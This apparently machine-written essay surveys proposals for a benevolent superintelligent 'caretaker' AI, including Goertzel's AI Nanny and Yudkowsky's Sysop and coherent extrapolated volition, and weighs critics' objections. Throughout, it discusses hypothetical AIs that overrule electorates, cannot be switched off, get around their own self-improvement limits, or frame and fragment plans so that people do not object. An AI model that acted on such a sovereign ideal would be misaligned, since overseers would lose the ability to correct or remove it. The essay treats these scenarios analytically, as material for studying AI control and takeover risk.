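# Proposals for a benevolent superintelligent caretaker of humanity, and their critics

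## What a caretaker AI is

A caretaker AI is a hypothetical machine, far more intelligent than any person, that looks after humanity and can overrule it. If one took charge and worked as intended, then some decades later nobody would die in a war, because missiles would not launch and army supply trucks would not start. New infections would disappear within days of the first case. Everyone would have food, a home and a doctor, whether or not they had a job. People would still hold elections, marry, argue and take up hobbies, and on most days they could forget that the machine was there. But it would also block a chemist's order for the ingredients of a nerve agent, shut down the computers of engineers trying to build a rival machine, and stay in control of a country that voted to leave the arrangement. Most people would still say they were glad to have the machine.

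Some writers have seriously proposed versions of this world, while others have only tried to describe them. The physicist Max Tegmark laid out twelve possible futures with advanced AI in his book *Life 3.0*. Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, summarized each in a line or two for the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark helped to found. In one, a "benevolent dictator" AI runs society and enforces strict rules that most people welcome. In another, a "protector god" AI steers events so discreetly that many people doubt it exists.

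The critics most relevant here think something would have gone wrong in such a world even if life there were comfortable, but they disagree about what that would be.

### Superintelligence and alignment

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. This is a higher bar than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) defines as a system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. In the usual account, a superintelligence would arise through an "intelligence explosion", in which people build a machine slightly cleverer than themselves, that machine builds a slightly cleverer one, and the process continues, perhaps too fast for anyone to interrupt.

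Whether a caretaker AI matches human intelligence or greatly exceeds it affects whether people could control it. If it were only as clever as a good civil servant, people could check its work and take the job back. A superintelligence, however, is supposed to be able to thwart any human attempt to limit its power. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, calls this an article of faith in the literature, which seems fair, since nobody has tested it and nearly every argument for or against a caretaker depends on it.

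Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals or values its makers intend. Bengio and colleagues instead apply the word to the result, which is an AI's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. They add that these humans may be developers, users, a particular community or society as a whole. An AI can therefore be perfectly aligned with some people without taking care of anyone else.

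A caretaker AI is a superintelligence with the power and the aim to protect and provide for humanity, even against human choices. Its acting against human choices is mainly what distinguishes it from a good health service, which also protects and provides for people.

### Tools, advisers and tyrants

Bostrom sorts powerful AIs into "castes". *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to his book on the subject, summarizes them. A genie carries out a command and then waits for another. An oracle only answers questions. A caretaker is closest to what Bostrom calls a sovereign, an AI that acts in the world on its own judgment.

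The genie is an obedient tool, and its obedience protects only the person giving the orders. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) considers an AGI that is strong enough to dominate humanity and follows its owners' goals exactly. It points out that if the owners are thoughtless or malicious, the AGI will pursue bad outcomes as effectively as it would have pursued good ones, and that anyone with a monopoly on it could take control of everybody else. Tegmark's "enslaved god", a superintelligence that humans confine and use for good or ill, is a tool of this kind. A caretaker would refuse a malicious order, which is why some people find the idea attractive. Others object because it could refuse an electorate as well as a dictator.

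In practice, there could be little difference between a tool and a caretaker. Bostrom thinks the castes could more or less imitate one another, so they do not differ in what they can ultimately do. An owner could also turn a tool into a caretaker with a single instruction, after which it may never need another. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who suggests that once people are satisfied that a godlike AI is fully aligned, they might as well prompt it to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

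Human oversight can also become nominal while the owner is still giving orders. A genie might describe its plan before acting, so that a person can veto it, but it cannot describe every consequence and has to choose what to mention. *Superintelligence 15* notes that if the genie is wrong about what people value, and does not know where it is wrong, it cannot point out the details that would have provoked the veto.

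An adviser that only speaks looks safer, since anyone can ignore advice, but people may not keep ignoring it. Bengio and colleagues use the term "passive loss of control" for a scenario in which people rely so heavily on AI for decisions that human control erodes without any seizure of power. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) described much the same process a decade earlier, in which AGIs begin as subservient tools, people hand them more and more decisions, and replacing them becomes harder over time. A society could end up with something close to a caretaker this way without anyone having proposed one. Unlike a caretaker, though, a pure adviser could do nothing if everyone decided to refuse its advice.

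A tyrant could also block people's choices without asking permission, but it lacks a caretaker AI's aim of looking after people for their own sake. It rules for its own ends, or for those of its owners, and looks after its subjects only so far as that is useful. People might find the two hard to tell apart on a given day, but over a lifetime a caretaker would keep their children healthy and safe, while a tyrant might let them die young.

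### Four questions to ask of any proposal

Caretaker proposals differ so much that it makes little sense to be for or against all of them. Asking the same four questions about each one reveals most of the differences.

Caretaker proposals differ in how much the AI controls. Tegmark's "gatekeeper" is near the low end, interfering only as much as it must to stop anyone from creating another superintelligence. Even this is substantial control, since technological progress in the gatekeeper's world stalls forever. The benevolent dictator, at the other end, runs society outright.

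Proposals differ in how long the caretaker would rule. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny" that would guard humanity for a fixed period and then give up control, whereas other proposals set no end date. The scope of the caretaker's power matters more the longer it rules, because people have often accepted powers in an emergency that they would never accept on behalf of all their descendants.

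A caretaker AI could follow its makers' judgment of what is good for people, the majority's, or each person's own. It could also follow what people would want if they had thought about it for longer, or whatever it concludes itself. The protector god, for instance, maximizes human happiness. Somebody had to choose that goal, and a person who would rather finish a difficult piece of work than be happy has good reason to ask who chose it.

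*Can people overrule it or remove it?* Bengio and colleagues define control as the ability to influence a system's behavior in a desired way, which includes adjusting or halting it. A loss of control scenario is one in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. This definition does not mention harm, so a caretaker that nobody can remove would count as a loss of control even if it were kind and people had voted for it. People can hardly organize to remove the protector god, because they do not believe it exists.

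The answers can combine in almost any way. One AI might have sweeping powers, an off switch and a twenty-year limit, while another has a single narrow power, no off switch and no end date. It is not obvious which of them a cautious person should prefer.

### What critics say people would lose

Critics of caretaker AI describe losses of four kinds, which are easy to run together.

- Status: humanity would fall from running its own world to the position of an animal in someone else's care, which is what the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had in mind in 1970 in suggesting that computers might keep us as pets.
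- Freedom: people would do as they pleased only for as long as something stronger let them.
- Dignity, the standing that entitles a person to respect however well or badly that person's life is going: the caretaker would treat adults as charges to manage.
- Meaning: if the machine did everything important, and did it better, nothing would be left that needed a human being's effort.

A person can suffer one of these losses without the others. A court composer under an absolute king might have had worthwhile work and plenty of admirers, but the king could have taken away any of his freedoms at any time.

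### Benevolence that fails and benevolence that works

The most familiar objection to a caretaker AI is that it might turn out not to be benevolent. Sotala and Yampolskiy give the standard reasons why even an AGI built to behave ethically might end up working against humanity's interests: human values are complicated, people are often unaware of their own, and moral philosophers have found no satisfactory way to formalize them. A machine told to maximize the satisfaction of human preferences, for example, might alter people's brains so that they want whatever is easiest to supply.

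This can be called failed benevolence. The four losses are different because they would remain even if the engineers succeeded. Proof beyond doubt that the AI means well, is good at its job and will stay that way would give people who feared a malfunction everything they asked for, but it would not satisfy those who complained that people would be pets. They might even say that the proof makes matters worse, because there would no longer be a respectable excuse for taking the power back.

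Sparrow explicitly separates harm from loss of control. The mainstream worry, in Sparrow's deliberately rude paraphrase, is "how do we ensure that AI does not eat us", and answering it would not settle what humanity's position would be afterwards. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) makes the same separation starting from a modern version of Aristotle's ethics, on which highly intelligent agents flourish by choosing their own projects and resisting arbitrary interference. On this view, an AI of good character would want a fair amount of independence. It would not inevitably try to make people worse off, but if it were capable enough, its independence would give it the potential to control us, and whether humans went on flourishing "would not be entirely up to us".

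Failed benevolence has a large literature of its own, and it is a danger with every kind of powerful AI. An oracle with the wrong goals can mislead the people who consult it, and a genie can misread an order. So studying this danger cannot show whether care is a good thing to want from a machine. Answering that question requires assuming that the caretaker means well and succeeds, and then asking what, if anything, is wrong with the result.

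Granting that a caretaker AI would be benevolent does not mean expecting it to be. Teslo wonders how anyone could establish that an AI was benevolent, and nobody has a good answer. This doubt is most serious for proposals that make the caretaker impossible to remove, because a mistake about its character would then be permanent. The two kinds of objection also overlap somewhat. The machine that rewires everyone's brains has made people content, so it has succeeded by its own standard. Whether it is benevolent depends on whose judgment of human good you apply.

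### The debate in late 2026

Caretaker AI used to be a topic for philosophers and novelists, but by November 2026 some people were discussing it as the likely outcome of work already under way. Teslo, three weeks after moving to San Francisco, reported that many people in AI circles there saw "handover", or yielding control to a benevolent AI, as one of the better outcomes, and that many thought AI systems might be only months from improving themselves into a superintelligence. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports handover. That estimate is one newcomer's impression and may be well off. Williams adds that the general public strongly dislikes handover. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, had rejected it the week before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*,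 thinks most AI companies and their leaders know handover is deeply unwanted but have no better plan. Mowshowitz also thinks every alternative is at least as bad, except not building superintelligence at all.

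## A temporary guardian: Goertzel's AI Nanny

*Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) proposes a temporary caretaker. Goertzel thought the Singularity, futurists' name for the upheaval that would follow an intelligence explosion, was probably near and could bring bliss or kill everyone. He therefore argued that people should first build a powerful but limited AI to keep the planet under control, and use the time to work out what kind of Singularity they wanted.

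Goertzel came to this idea reluctantly, after finding fault with the alternatives. The inventor Ray Kurzweil wanted people to give up only the most dangerous technologies, but Goertzel doubted that slow-moving regulators could enforce this. The computer scientist Bill Joy wanted people to give up far more. Goertzel objected that if the US stopped work on AI, China and Russia would treat it as an opportunity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, wanted to begin with a "Friendly AI", which would keep its concern for people while rewriting itself into a superintelligence. According to Goertzel, nobody had any idea how to make one.

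### The specification

Goertzel's nanny would be somewhat more intelligent than people. It would have access to worldwide surveillance, both online and in the physical world. It would control a massive force of robots and have connections to robot factories, self-driving cars and the automation systems in homes and offices. It would also contain an explicit set of goals, and would choose whichever actions it calculated would best achieve them. Those goals would include seven rules:

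- It has a strong inhibition against modifying its goals.
- It has a strong inhibition against rapidly modifying its general intelligence.
- It must cede control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.
- It must help to abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of useful things such as food, water, housing and computers.
- It must stop anyone from developing technology that could keep it from achieving its other goals.
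- It has a strong inhibition against doing anything with results that a strong majority of people would reject if they heard about the plan beforehand.
- It must be open-minded when intelligent, thoughtful people suggest that it is misinterpreting its goals.

Goertzel offers the AI Nanny only as a rough sketch of a class of systems. By "somewhat" more intelligent than humans, he means about as far above humans as humans are above apes. Despite the mild wording, a nanny with that lead and so many robots would be a full caretaker AI.

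Under the rule about majorities, the nanny has to predict what people would think if they knew what it was about to do, rather than hold a vote. When Althaus (2011), in *LINK*, posted the proposal on the forum LessWrong, a commenter called jimrandomh pointed out several flaws in this rule. Whether people object to a plan depends heavily on how it is presented, which the nanny could control. It could break an objectionable plan into innocent-looking pieces, or do something too complicated for anyone to follow. After some decades of good service, most people might trust it so much that they objected to nothing.

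The LessWrong wiki entry *Nanny AI* paraphrases Goertzel's rule as a reluctance to act against humanity's "extrapolated desires". This wording is closer to Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which concerns what people would want if they knew more and thought better. Goertzel's rule concerns only what they would say if told the plan.

### Five premises

The argument for building a nanny has five premises, of which the first four are factual and the last is a value judgment.

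Goertzel's first premise is that it is impracticable to halt the exponential advance of technology, even if people wanted to. Goertzel expects the major powers to ignore any call to stop, which is hard to reconcile with one of the two suggested routes to a nanny, where those same powers agree to put a machine in charge of the planet. If they could agree on that, they could presumably agree on a ban. One possible reply is that a ban has to survive every change of government, whereas countries would have to agree on a nanny only once. But the nanny has that advantage only because no country could back out later.

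Second, individuals and small groups can do more and more damage with less and less intelligence and money. Goertzel imagines a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young scientists teaming up with terrorists. This is plausible, but the essay doesn't measure the trend, and it leaves out defense. If cheap biotechnology helps one group make a virus, it may help another make the vaccine, so the argument holds only if attack gets easier faster than defense does.

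The third premise, that humans will be less and less able to monitor dangerous technology, fits poorly with a later passage in Goertzel's essay. Goertzel responds to a critic who says the surveillance would be too hard to build by recommending David Brin's *The Transparent Society*, which argues that everyone will soon be able to see what everyone else is doing. If so, people might be able to do the monitoring themselves. They would still need help interpreting what they saw, but perhaps not from anything like an AI Nanny. Another commenter on Althaus's post remarked that anyone with all those robots and connections would need only mildly intelligent systems to do a lot of good.

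The fifth premise, that a permanent or very long constraint on new technology is undesirable, explains why the nanny has to leave. But the nanny's 200-year term is already long, and Goertzel admits that the number is somewhat arbitrary. He also soon departed from the premise. *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (Goertzel, 2012) describes a nanny that might delay the Singularity until people understand it better or might forestall it "eternally". The paper is partly a forecast. The philosopher David Chalmers had suggested that if no Singularity arrives in the next few centuries, the most likely reason is that humans or human-level AIs gave up trying to create one. Goertzel presents the nanny as a plausible way for that to happen. This is fine as a prediction, but recommending an eternal nanny would mean recommending a permanent ruler, to which the nanny metaphor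 no longer applies.

### Whether a nanny is easier to build

Goertzel's case depends most on the fourth premise, that a nanny is significantly easier to build than a technology likely to launch a good Singularity. Otherwise, there is little reason to build a nanny first.

Goertzel argued that a Friendly AI would have to rewrite itself repeatedly while keeping its goals intact, which raises difficult philosophical and technical problems. Its makers would also face the uncertainty of creating something massively more intelligent than themselves. A nanny would hardly rewrite itself, so its makers could avoid most of these difficulties. That would leave "merely" a very large engineering project, which Goertzel thought might take a couple of decades if people made a serious effort.

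Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon disagreed in a 2012 paper for the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that studied AGI safety. According to LessWrong's summary, they objected that programming a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of programming a Friendly AI. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), Goertzel complained that the paper gave no reasons for this. Muehlhauser's reason was an argument by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro that advanced AIs will want to improve themselves because this makes them better at achieving whatever goals they have. Goertzel thought the argument worked only for AIs competing with rough equals, and a nanny would have none. In Part 2 (2012), Muehlhauser replied that the argument did not depend on competition.

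Muehlhauser seems right about this. A nanny ordered to abolish disease could do so sooner if it were more intelligent, whether or not it had a rival. Only the inhibition would keep it from making itself more intelligent, so the engineers have to make the inhibition hold in a machine that always has a reason to get around it. The inhibition also covers only *rapid* changes. A nanny that improved by 2 percent a year, on any scale, would be at about fifty times its original level by year 200.

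Goals can also go wrong in a machine that never rewrites itself. On LessWrong, jimrandomh pointed out that the world changes, and so do the definitions an AI uses to understand it. Goertzel hopes one day to exist as several copies, some of them merged with AIs. If people start copying themselves 150 years after the nanny is launched, it will have to decide, without instructions from its designers, whether each copy counts toward a strong majority of humans.

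Goertzel concedes that the difficulty of turning an AGI into a nanny depends on how the AGI works. It should be manageable if the AGI has explicit goals, as in his own OpenCog project. It could be much harder if the AGI closely imitates a human brain and its designers only weakly understand what is going on inside. Goertzel expected the first kind to arrive first, but the leading AI systems of 2026 are much closer to the second. They are neural networks trained on data, and they contain no list of goals to which anyone could add a rule about 200 years.

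Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, went further than Muehlhauser and Salamon. He thought a nanny looked even harder to build than a Friendly AI, because it faces much the same problems and must also carry out a specific wish. That is probably too strong, since avoiding repeated self-rewriting removes one hard problem. But the engineers would still have to specify what people care about, get the machine to adopt it and keep its interpretation sound for two centuries, all in a system that already controls the world's robots. The fourth premise may well be true, but it saves less work than Goertzel suggests.

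The comparison with a Friendly superintelligence is also the wrong one, if Chalmers is right in *The Singularity*. A nanny may be easier to build than a Friendly superintelligence, but it is certainly harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence, because it has to meet extra requirements. By the time somebody finishes a nanny, somebody else will probably have an ordinary system one level more intelligent, and the nanny will be obsolete. Chalmers thought a worldwide project with far more resources than any other might avoid this, but he doubted that countries could coordinate one. A single breakaway team could leave the world worse off than if nobody had tried. Chalmers still thought the idea deserved serious consideration.

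### Goertzel's answers to complaints

After discussing the AI Nanny with people for about a year, Goertzel answers their complaints one by one. His answers vary a lot in quality.

One objection is that a nanny would require a world government. "OK, yes it would … sort of", Goertzel replies. Either one party installs the nanny without asking anyone, or the most powerful governments cooperate far more than they do today. Goertzel thinks they will find this easier once the dangers are obvious. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, are less hopeful. They think a nanny may need a united world government, which is unlikely to form peacefully under current conditions. One might form after a disaster, such as an AI-based computer virus that wrecked infrastructure across the world, or if one country gained an overwhelming military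 advantage. Even then, a few "rogue states" might have to be forced to join. They also warn that a rival might launch a nuclear strike to prevent the creation of any AI intended to stop all others. This makes installing a nanny without asking anyone very dangerous, and Goertzel hardly discusses it.

Another complaint is that the developers might secretly program the nanny to obey only them. Goertzel answers that if others suspected this, they would probably capture and torture the developers to get the password. This is a poor deterrent, because suspicious people might torture honest developers too, and a developer with a working password would have an army of robots for protection. Goertzel's better answer is that an open, international and democratic project would make a secret override less likely. This would work best if outsiders could read the nanny's goals in its code, which again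 assumes the explicit kind of AI that Goertzel favored.

Someone might spot a fatal flaw soon after the nanny starts, when it is too late to undo. Goertzel's entire answer to this problem is "Oops." Elsewhere in the essay, he recommends getting a feel for how the nanny works in practice before giving it too much power, and the rule about open-mindedness is supposed to let people correct its mistakes. Goertzel admits that the nanny might misinterpret that rule too. On LessWrong, jimrandomh noted that the rule is also a security hole, because a machine that is open to good corrections is to some extent open to bad ones. An off switch would raise a similar problem, because whoever captured it could disable the world's protection.

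The last objection is that the whole idea is odious. Goertzel, a self-described rebel who hates bosses, agrees, but he argues that government is odious too and that armed gangs would take over without it. In his view, people did not need government in the Stone Age, when there were few of them and they had few dangerous technologies, but they need it now and will soon need an AI Nanny for the same reason. He asks anyone who dislikes the idea to propose something less odious that is still moderately realistic.

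The challenge is fair, but the comparison with government makes the nanny seem more tolerable than it would be. There are nearly two hundred governments, so a person can sometimes leave a bad one. Officials are no cleverer than the people they govern, they grow old, and crowds have occasionally overthrown them. These facts have made government tolerable, and none of them would be true of the nanny. The essay shows that something odious can be worth having, but not that the nanny would be.

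### Year 30

Suppose the nanny has been in charge for 30 years. There are no wars, cancer is gone, and humanity holds a referendum on whether to build an AI smarter than the nanny. Eighty percent vote yes, and a team of engineers starts work.

Suppose 80 percent of humanity votes to let a laboratory build an AI smarter than the nanny. The nanny must prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to carry out its goals, and a smarter AI is a clear example, so it should close the laboratory. But it also has a strong inhibition against doing things that a strong majority would oppose, which would include closing the laboratory. Quietly delaying the engineers' chip shipments would not resolve the conflict, because people would oppose that too if they knew about it.

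The other rules do not help much. The requirement to cede control *within* 200 years seems to allow an earlier handover, but Goertzel, answering a critic, accepts that people who learned to build a Friendly AI after only 20 years would have to wait another 180, and he advises patience. If the nanny works, nobody will die in the meantime. The voters could argue that the ban on threatening technology was never meant to cover a successor that the public had chosen. The nanny would have to listen with an open mind to intelligent, thoughtful humans, but it would decide who they were and would not have to agree with them. The duty to abolish involuntary death could be a reason to allow the new AI or to block it, depending on whether that AI would cure aging or kill everyone.

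Goertzel does not say which rule prevails. A nanny that chooses the actions that best achieve its goals would presumably weigh the rules against each other, but he gives no weights and does not say whether 80 percent counts as a "strong" majority.

Any way of settling the matter has a drawback. If the ban on threatening technology takes priority, people have a veto over everything except the nanny's replacement, which is the decision they would most want to make. If the majority takes priority, the nanny cannot stop a catastrophe that the majority supports, even though people supposedly need a nanny because they are bad at preventing catastrophes. If the nanny weighs the two, its own judgment is final, which makes it a sovereign in Bostrom's sense on this question.

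Carl Shulman, another commenter on Althaus's post, suggested that the ban would probably cover only "unauthorized/unsupervised" work. This is a sensible repair, but it leaves open whether the nanny or the voters would do the authorizing. If the nanny decides, it can overrule the voters, and if the voters decide, the ban cannot stop work they approve. The nanny's makers want it both to suppress rivals and to respect public opinion. A more detailed specification could settle who decides, but it could not satisfy both aims.

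### The handover

Children eventually outgrow a human nanny and run their own lives, but Goertzel's nanny must cede control to a more intelligent AI, so humanity may never regain control of the world. The rule does not require the new AI to be friendly. Goertzel clearly intends that it should be, but a nanny that followed the rule literally could hand over the planet to the first more intelligent AI it found as its 200-year deadline approached.

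Someone would also have to develop the successor. As jimrandomh pointed out, this takes research and prototypes, and the successor is itself a threatening technology. The nanny could allow experiments with AIs weaker than itself, but these would not show how a stronger one behaves. The nanny would eventually have to judge whether a smarter AI was safe to put in charge, which is the problem people face now and would build the nanny to postpone. Two hundred years of study might solve it. Goertzel writes of what happens afterward, "I have no effing idea, and that's the whole point".

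If the problem is still unsolved in year 200, Goertzel suggests relaunching the nanny for another couple of hundred years, perhaps with a better condition for ceding control. Richard Kennaway, who also commented on the post, recognized the pattern from politics. Sir Robert Peel introduced Britain's present income tax as a temporary measure in 1842. It expires every year, and Parliament always renews it. Parliament can refuse, but after leaving the important decisions to a machine for two centuries, humanity would be badly out of practice at making them, and renewal would look like the safe choice.

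### Later versions

Several writers have proposed less intelligent versions of the guardian. Turchin and colleagues distinguish four levels of nanny. The lowest is a surveillance system with little intelligence that enforces a worldwide ban on self-improving AI. The second, which countries might build together as they built the CERN physics laboratory, is an AI that relies more on an enormous store of knowledge than on quick thinking. The third is an "AI police", a network of narrow AIs that watch for dangerous systems. The fourth is Goertzel's own nanny, which Turchin and colleagues regard as a superintelligence as hard to control as any other. They hope that a weaker system might be able to control research while remaining under human control.

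They consider it a safety feature if such an AI's inner workings are hard to understand. A nanny made of many opaque neural networks would struggle to improve itself and would be too large to escape onto the internet. But the same machine could also leave its designers unsure of its goals, which is why Goertzel worried about opacity.

The second level could also include an "AI king", a computer copy of a human mind that runs faster than a living person and mainly works to stop other AIs. *First human upload as AI Nanny* develops this idea, arguing that such a system would be less risky. But power could certainly corrupt a copy of a human, so the proposal gives up one of Goertzel's better arguments. When critics said that power would corrupt the nanny, he replied that this is a fact about human psychology and need not apply to machines.

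The simpler versions also do less for people. A surveillance system that enforces a ban does not cure disease or build houses, while Goertzel's nanny was supposed to provide for people as well as protect them. Giving up those benefits may be worthwhile, since the case for the nanny rests on danger and the five premises do not mention disease or poverty.

More recently, Goertzel has argued for a very different approach, "decentralized acceleration", in a debate that Shapira introduces in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*. The abstract of a 2026 talk, in Lifeboat Foundation's *The Path to Robust deAGI*, describes plans for an AGI that runs on community-owned computers so that no single company or state can capture it. In remarks reported by IT Brief New Zealand, Goertzel said that AI could do some good under a rational and truly democratic government, and might get out of control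 without one. In the 2011 essay, Goertzel also favored an open and democratic project, but it was to end with one machine in control of everything. A nanny would probably have trouble controlling a network that no company or state could capture.

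## AI sovereigns that act on humanity's behalf

Goertzel's AI nanny would have to give up control within 200 years, but a sovereign, in Bostrom's sense, has an open-ended mandate, so its aim matters even more. People who have proposed sovereigns disagree mainly about what that aim should be.

### Why anyone would want a sovereign

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes castes of AI that would each respond differently to, say, a dangerous new flu. An oracle would tell a health minister how to stop it, if the minister asked. A genie would stop it on command. A sovereign would notice the outbreak, stop it, and move on to whatever it thought mattered next, all without instructions from the minister. *Superintelligence 15* points out that an AI that worked in an office and never took over anything would also count as a sovereign, but this section is about sovereigns with power over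 everybody.

Bostrom thinks it is less obvious than it seems that the oracle is the safest of the three and the sovereign the most dangerous, partly because oracles and genies may depend on a single human. An oracle that works perfectly will still answer a dictator's questions, while a sovereign could refuse to help.

Supervision also takes time, because someone has to give instructions and approve plans. Checking in once a day would cause little delay, but the work would become very slow if a person had to understand every choice the AI made about its own internal resources. A closely supervised AI might then lose out to less supervised rivals, especially if the supervision mostly guarded against disasters that were unlikely anyway.

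These are decent reasons to want a sovereign with the right aim, but they don't help if the aim is wrong. In that case a genie has an advantage, because its owner can at least stop giving it orders.

### The Sysop

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) describes an early version of the idea. Yudkowsky expected a friendly superintelligence to become a "Sysop" (system operator), the underlying operating system for the whole Solar System. It would first develop nanotechnology as fast as possible and sweep the Earth with tiny machines. It would then let each person either upload (move their mind into a computer) and receive a six-billionth of the Solar System, or stay on Earth, perhaps just while they thought about it.

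After that, the Sysop would mostly keep people from harming each other. Someone who hated interference might hardly notice the Sysop. They could do anything they liked with their own matter, but if they tried to turn it into a laser aimed at someone else's house, they would get an "illegal operation" error. Yudkowsky thought this picture was far too human to be a real forecast, but he used it to argue that an all-powerful machine would not have to meddle in people's lives.

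He argued for a single Sysop by criticizing the alternative in Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, where most people live as software in many independent communities called polises. If attack is easier than defense, one aggressor is enough to start a war. If defense is easier, a polis's ruling class could create and torture trillions of victims, and no outsider could break in to help. He also argued that if every new superintelligence could found a polis, most might be good, but eventually one would be an aggressor and take over everyone who was not already protected.

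This is a good argument because it works however military technology turns out. But it only supports a machine that prevents conquest and torture, and people could accept that without wanting the machine to run anything else. The Sysop would let people choose where to live, but nobody could choose to live without it, because it would keep a presence even on Earth ("utterly unobtrusive, one hopes"). Yudkowsky thought the AI, rather than its programmers, should decide whether to bring this scenario about. A friendly AI should become a Sysop only if it concluded that doing so would have the best results, and it would have to weigh the frustration of people who simply hate Sysops against the benefits.

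Within three years, he had become less sure of the consent rule at the center of the scenario. He had been a libertarian who ruled out even the smallest touch without consent. But a six-month-old baby's own wishes may not include growing into a human adult, and an AI that followed only those wishes might turn the baby into something else. If the AI's makers built in a strict consent rule and it turned out to be a mistake, people would be stuck with it forever. So he looked for a way to leave the choice of rules to humanity.

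### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) introduces CEV with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. In a clear sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this kind of wanting his *volition*. A helpful AI would have to work out Fred's volition, because giving him box A would not get him the diamond. CEV applies the same idea to everyone at once.

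The proposal gives everyone alive a say, and the programmers get no more than anyone else. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of it, includes young children and uncontacted tribes who have never heard of AI. It leaves out animals and the dead, on the grounds that the living can bring them in later. If people would care about cows after thinking it through, the AI would protect cows. Giving cows a vote would be hard to undo, and nobody knows what a cow's extrapolated wishes would be.

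A commenter on the page objected that equal weighting is only one of many ways to decide who counts and by how much. A rich person might prefer to weight people by their present influence, and someone with many children might want to count future generations. Equal weighting is meant to prevent a fight over who controls the AI, but it would take influence away from almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved, who are the people best placed to start that fight.

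The AI would estimate what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and "had grown up farther together". In principle, it would model each person's mind and predict the effect of adding new knowledge, a year of thinking and fifty years of growing up. It would include the effects of people talking to each other, since nobody grows up in isolation.

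The third condition matters most. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve because he hates him, but says it is because Steve hurts people. Fred believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and if his hatred faded, he would be horrified that he had ever considered killing Steve. Yudkowsky would therefore leave the murder out of Fred's volition.

The AI would track three problems in extrapolating what people want. "Spread" is unpredictability, such as a 30 percent chance that you will want a banana tomorrow. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, such as refusing the banana if you had it and complaining if you didn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. It ranges from short, where they would agree as soon as they heard the explanation, to long, where they would find their own volition incomprehensible.

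CEV considers how strong and clear a preference is as well as how many people hold it, so a weak, muddled preference held by 60 percent of humanity could lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 percent. It also requires less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Yudkowsky imagines an 80 percent chance that our distant future selves will place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive today could follow. That may not be a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but it probably is a reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

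Later in the same essay, Yudkowsky decided that these rules belonged in a description of a good society but not necessarily in the AI's starting instructions. He reasoned that if every change required a compromise, humanity might never move beyond the programmers' first attempt. But the rules also protect minorities, because they make a plan easier to block than to pass. Without them, a large enough majority could rewrite everything.

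Where people disagree, the AI should mostly do nothing. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone would want not to be turned into paperclips, but they might never agree on pizza toppings, so the AI should prevent the first and stay out of the second. If an important question depends on a decision humanity has not made yet, the AI should keep the options open. If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate at all, it should call a programmer or shut itself down, because "humanity doesn't want anything in particular" is a possible answer and the AI must not invent a different one.

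### Safeguards against a parent's plan

Yudkowsky meant CEV as a starting point, not as an AI that would carry out its own plan for everyone. One of its first jobs would be to work out what code humanity would want it to run, and the answer might be a constitution, a different kind of AI or no AI at all. He hoped it would give civilization "emergency first aid" without doing humanity's work for it. He guessed that it would set a few background rules, which people could learn as they learn the laws of nature, rather than try to improve every detail of their lives. As people became wiser, their actual decisions would come closer to their volitions, and they could take over by voting directly.

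The programmers could switch the AI off before the final launch, but they could never steer it. They might appoint a "Last Judge", a tolerant, broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. After a no, they could try a different way of extrapolating, but Yudkowsky would allow them about three attempts. Picking one outcome from three gives them about 1.6 bits (log₂ 3) of influence over the future. If they searched sixteen versions for one they liked, they would be choosing the future themselves.

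It is hard to know what the judge should do with a shocking result. An American from 1800 would be horrified by parts of the year 2000, in many cases by its racial equality. In an example on Arbital, ancient Greeks build a CEV, look at the result and are appalled that nobody in it dies gloriously in battle. If they refuse on principle to look, a bug might turn their world into paperclips. A judge who can catch the bug can also veto moral progress, and Yudkowsky has no clean solution to this.

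Arbital is also more cautious about timing than the 2004 essay. It recommends CEV for a project's second AI, after a more limited machine has dealt with the immediate danger. Goertzel's plan follows the same order, but its first machine would govern the world instead of carrying out a particular task.

### When the majority is selfish

CEV relies on people being fairly decent once they have thought things through. Yudkowsky guessed that most would be, but called his reasoning on this point worthless. If 80 percent of people, fully extrapolated, would happily let anyone with a computer create conscious beings and torture them, CEV would allow it, since no voter would be at risk. He considered this a real possibility but refused to add a bill of rights to rule it out. If he wrote down ten rights, he expected to get at least three wrong, and he thought choosing them would amount to taking over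 the world.

Arbital proposes extrapolating the volition of the project's contributors as a separate group and giving that group a single yes-or-no vote on the result of extrapolating humanity's. If they reject it, the AI tries again, leaving out any part of a person that would ignore everyone else if it had unchecked power. If they reject the second result too, the AI shuts down. This may well be a sensible precaution, but it gives the contributors a special vote, which CEV was designed to avoid.

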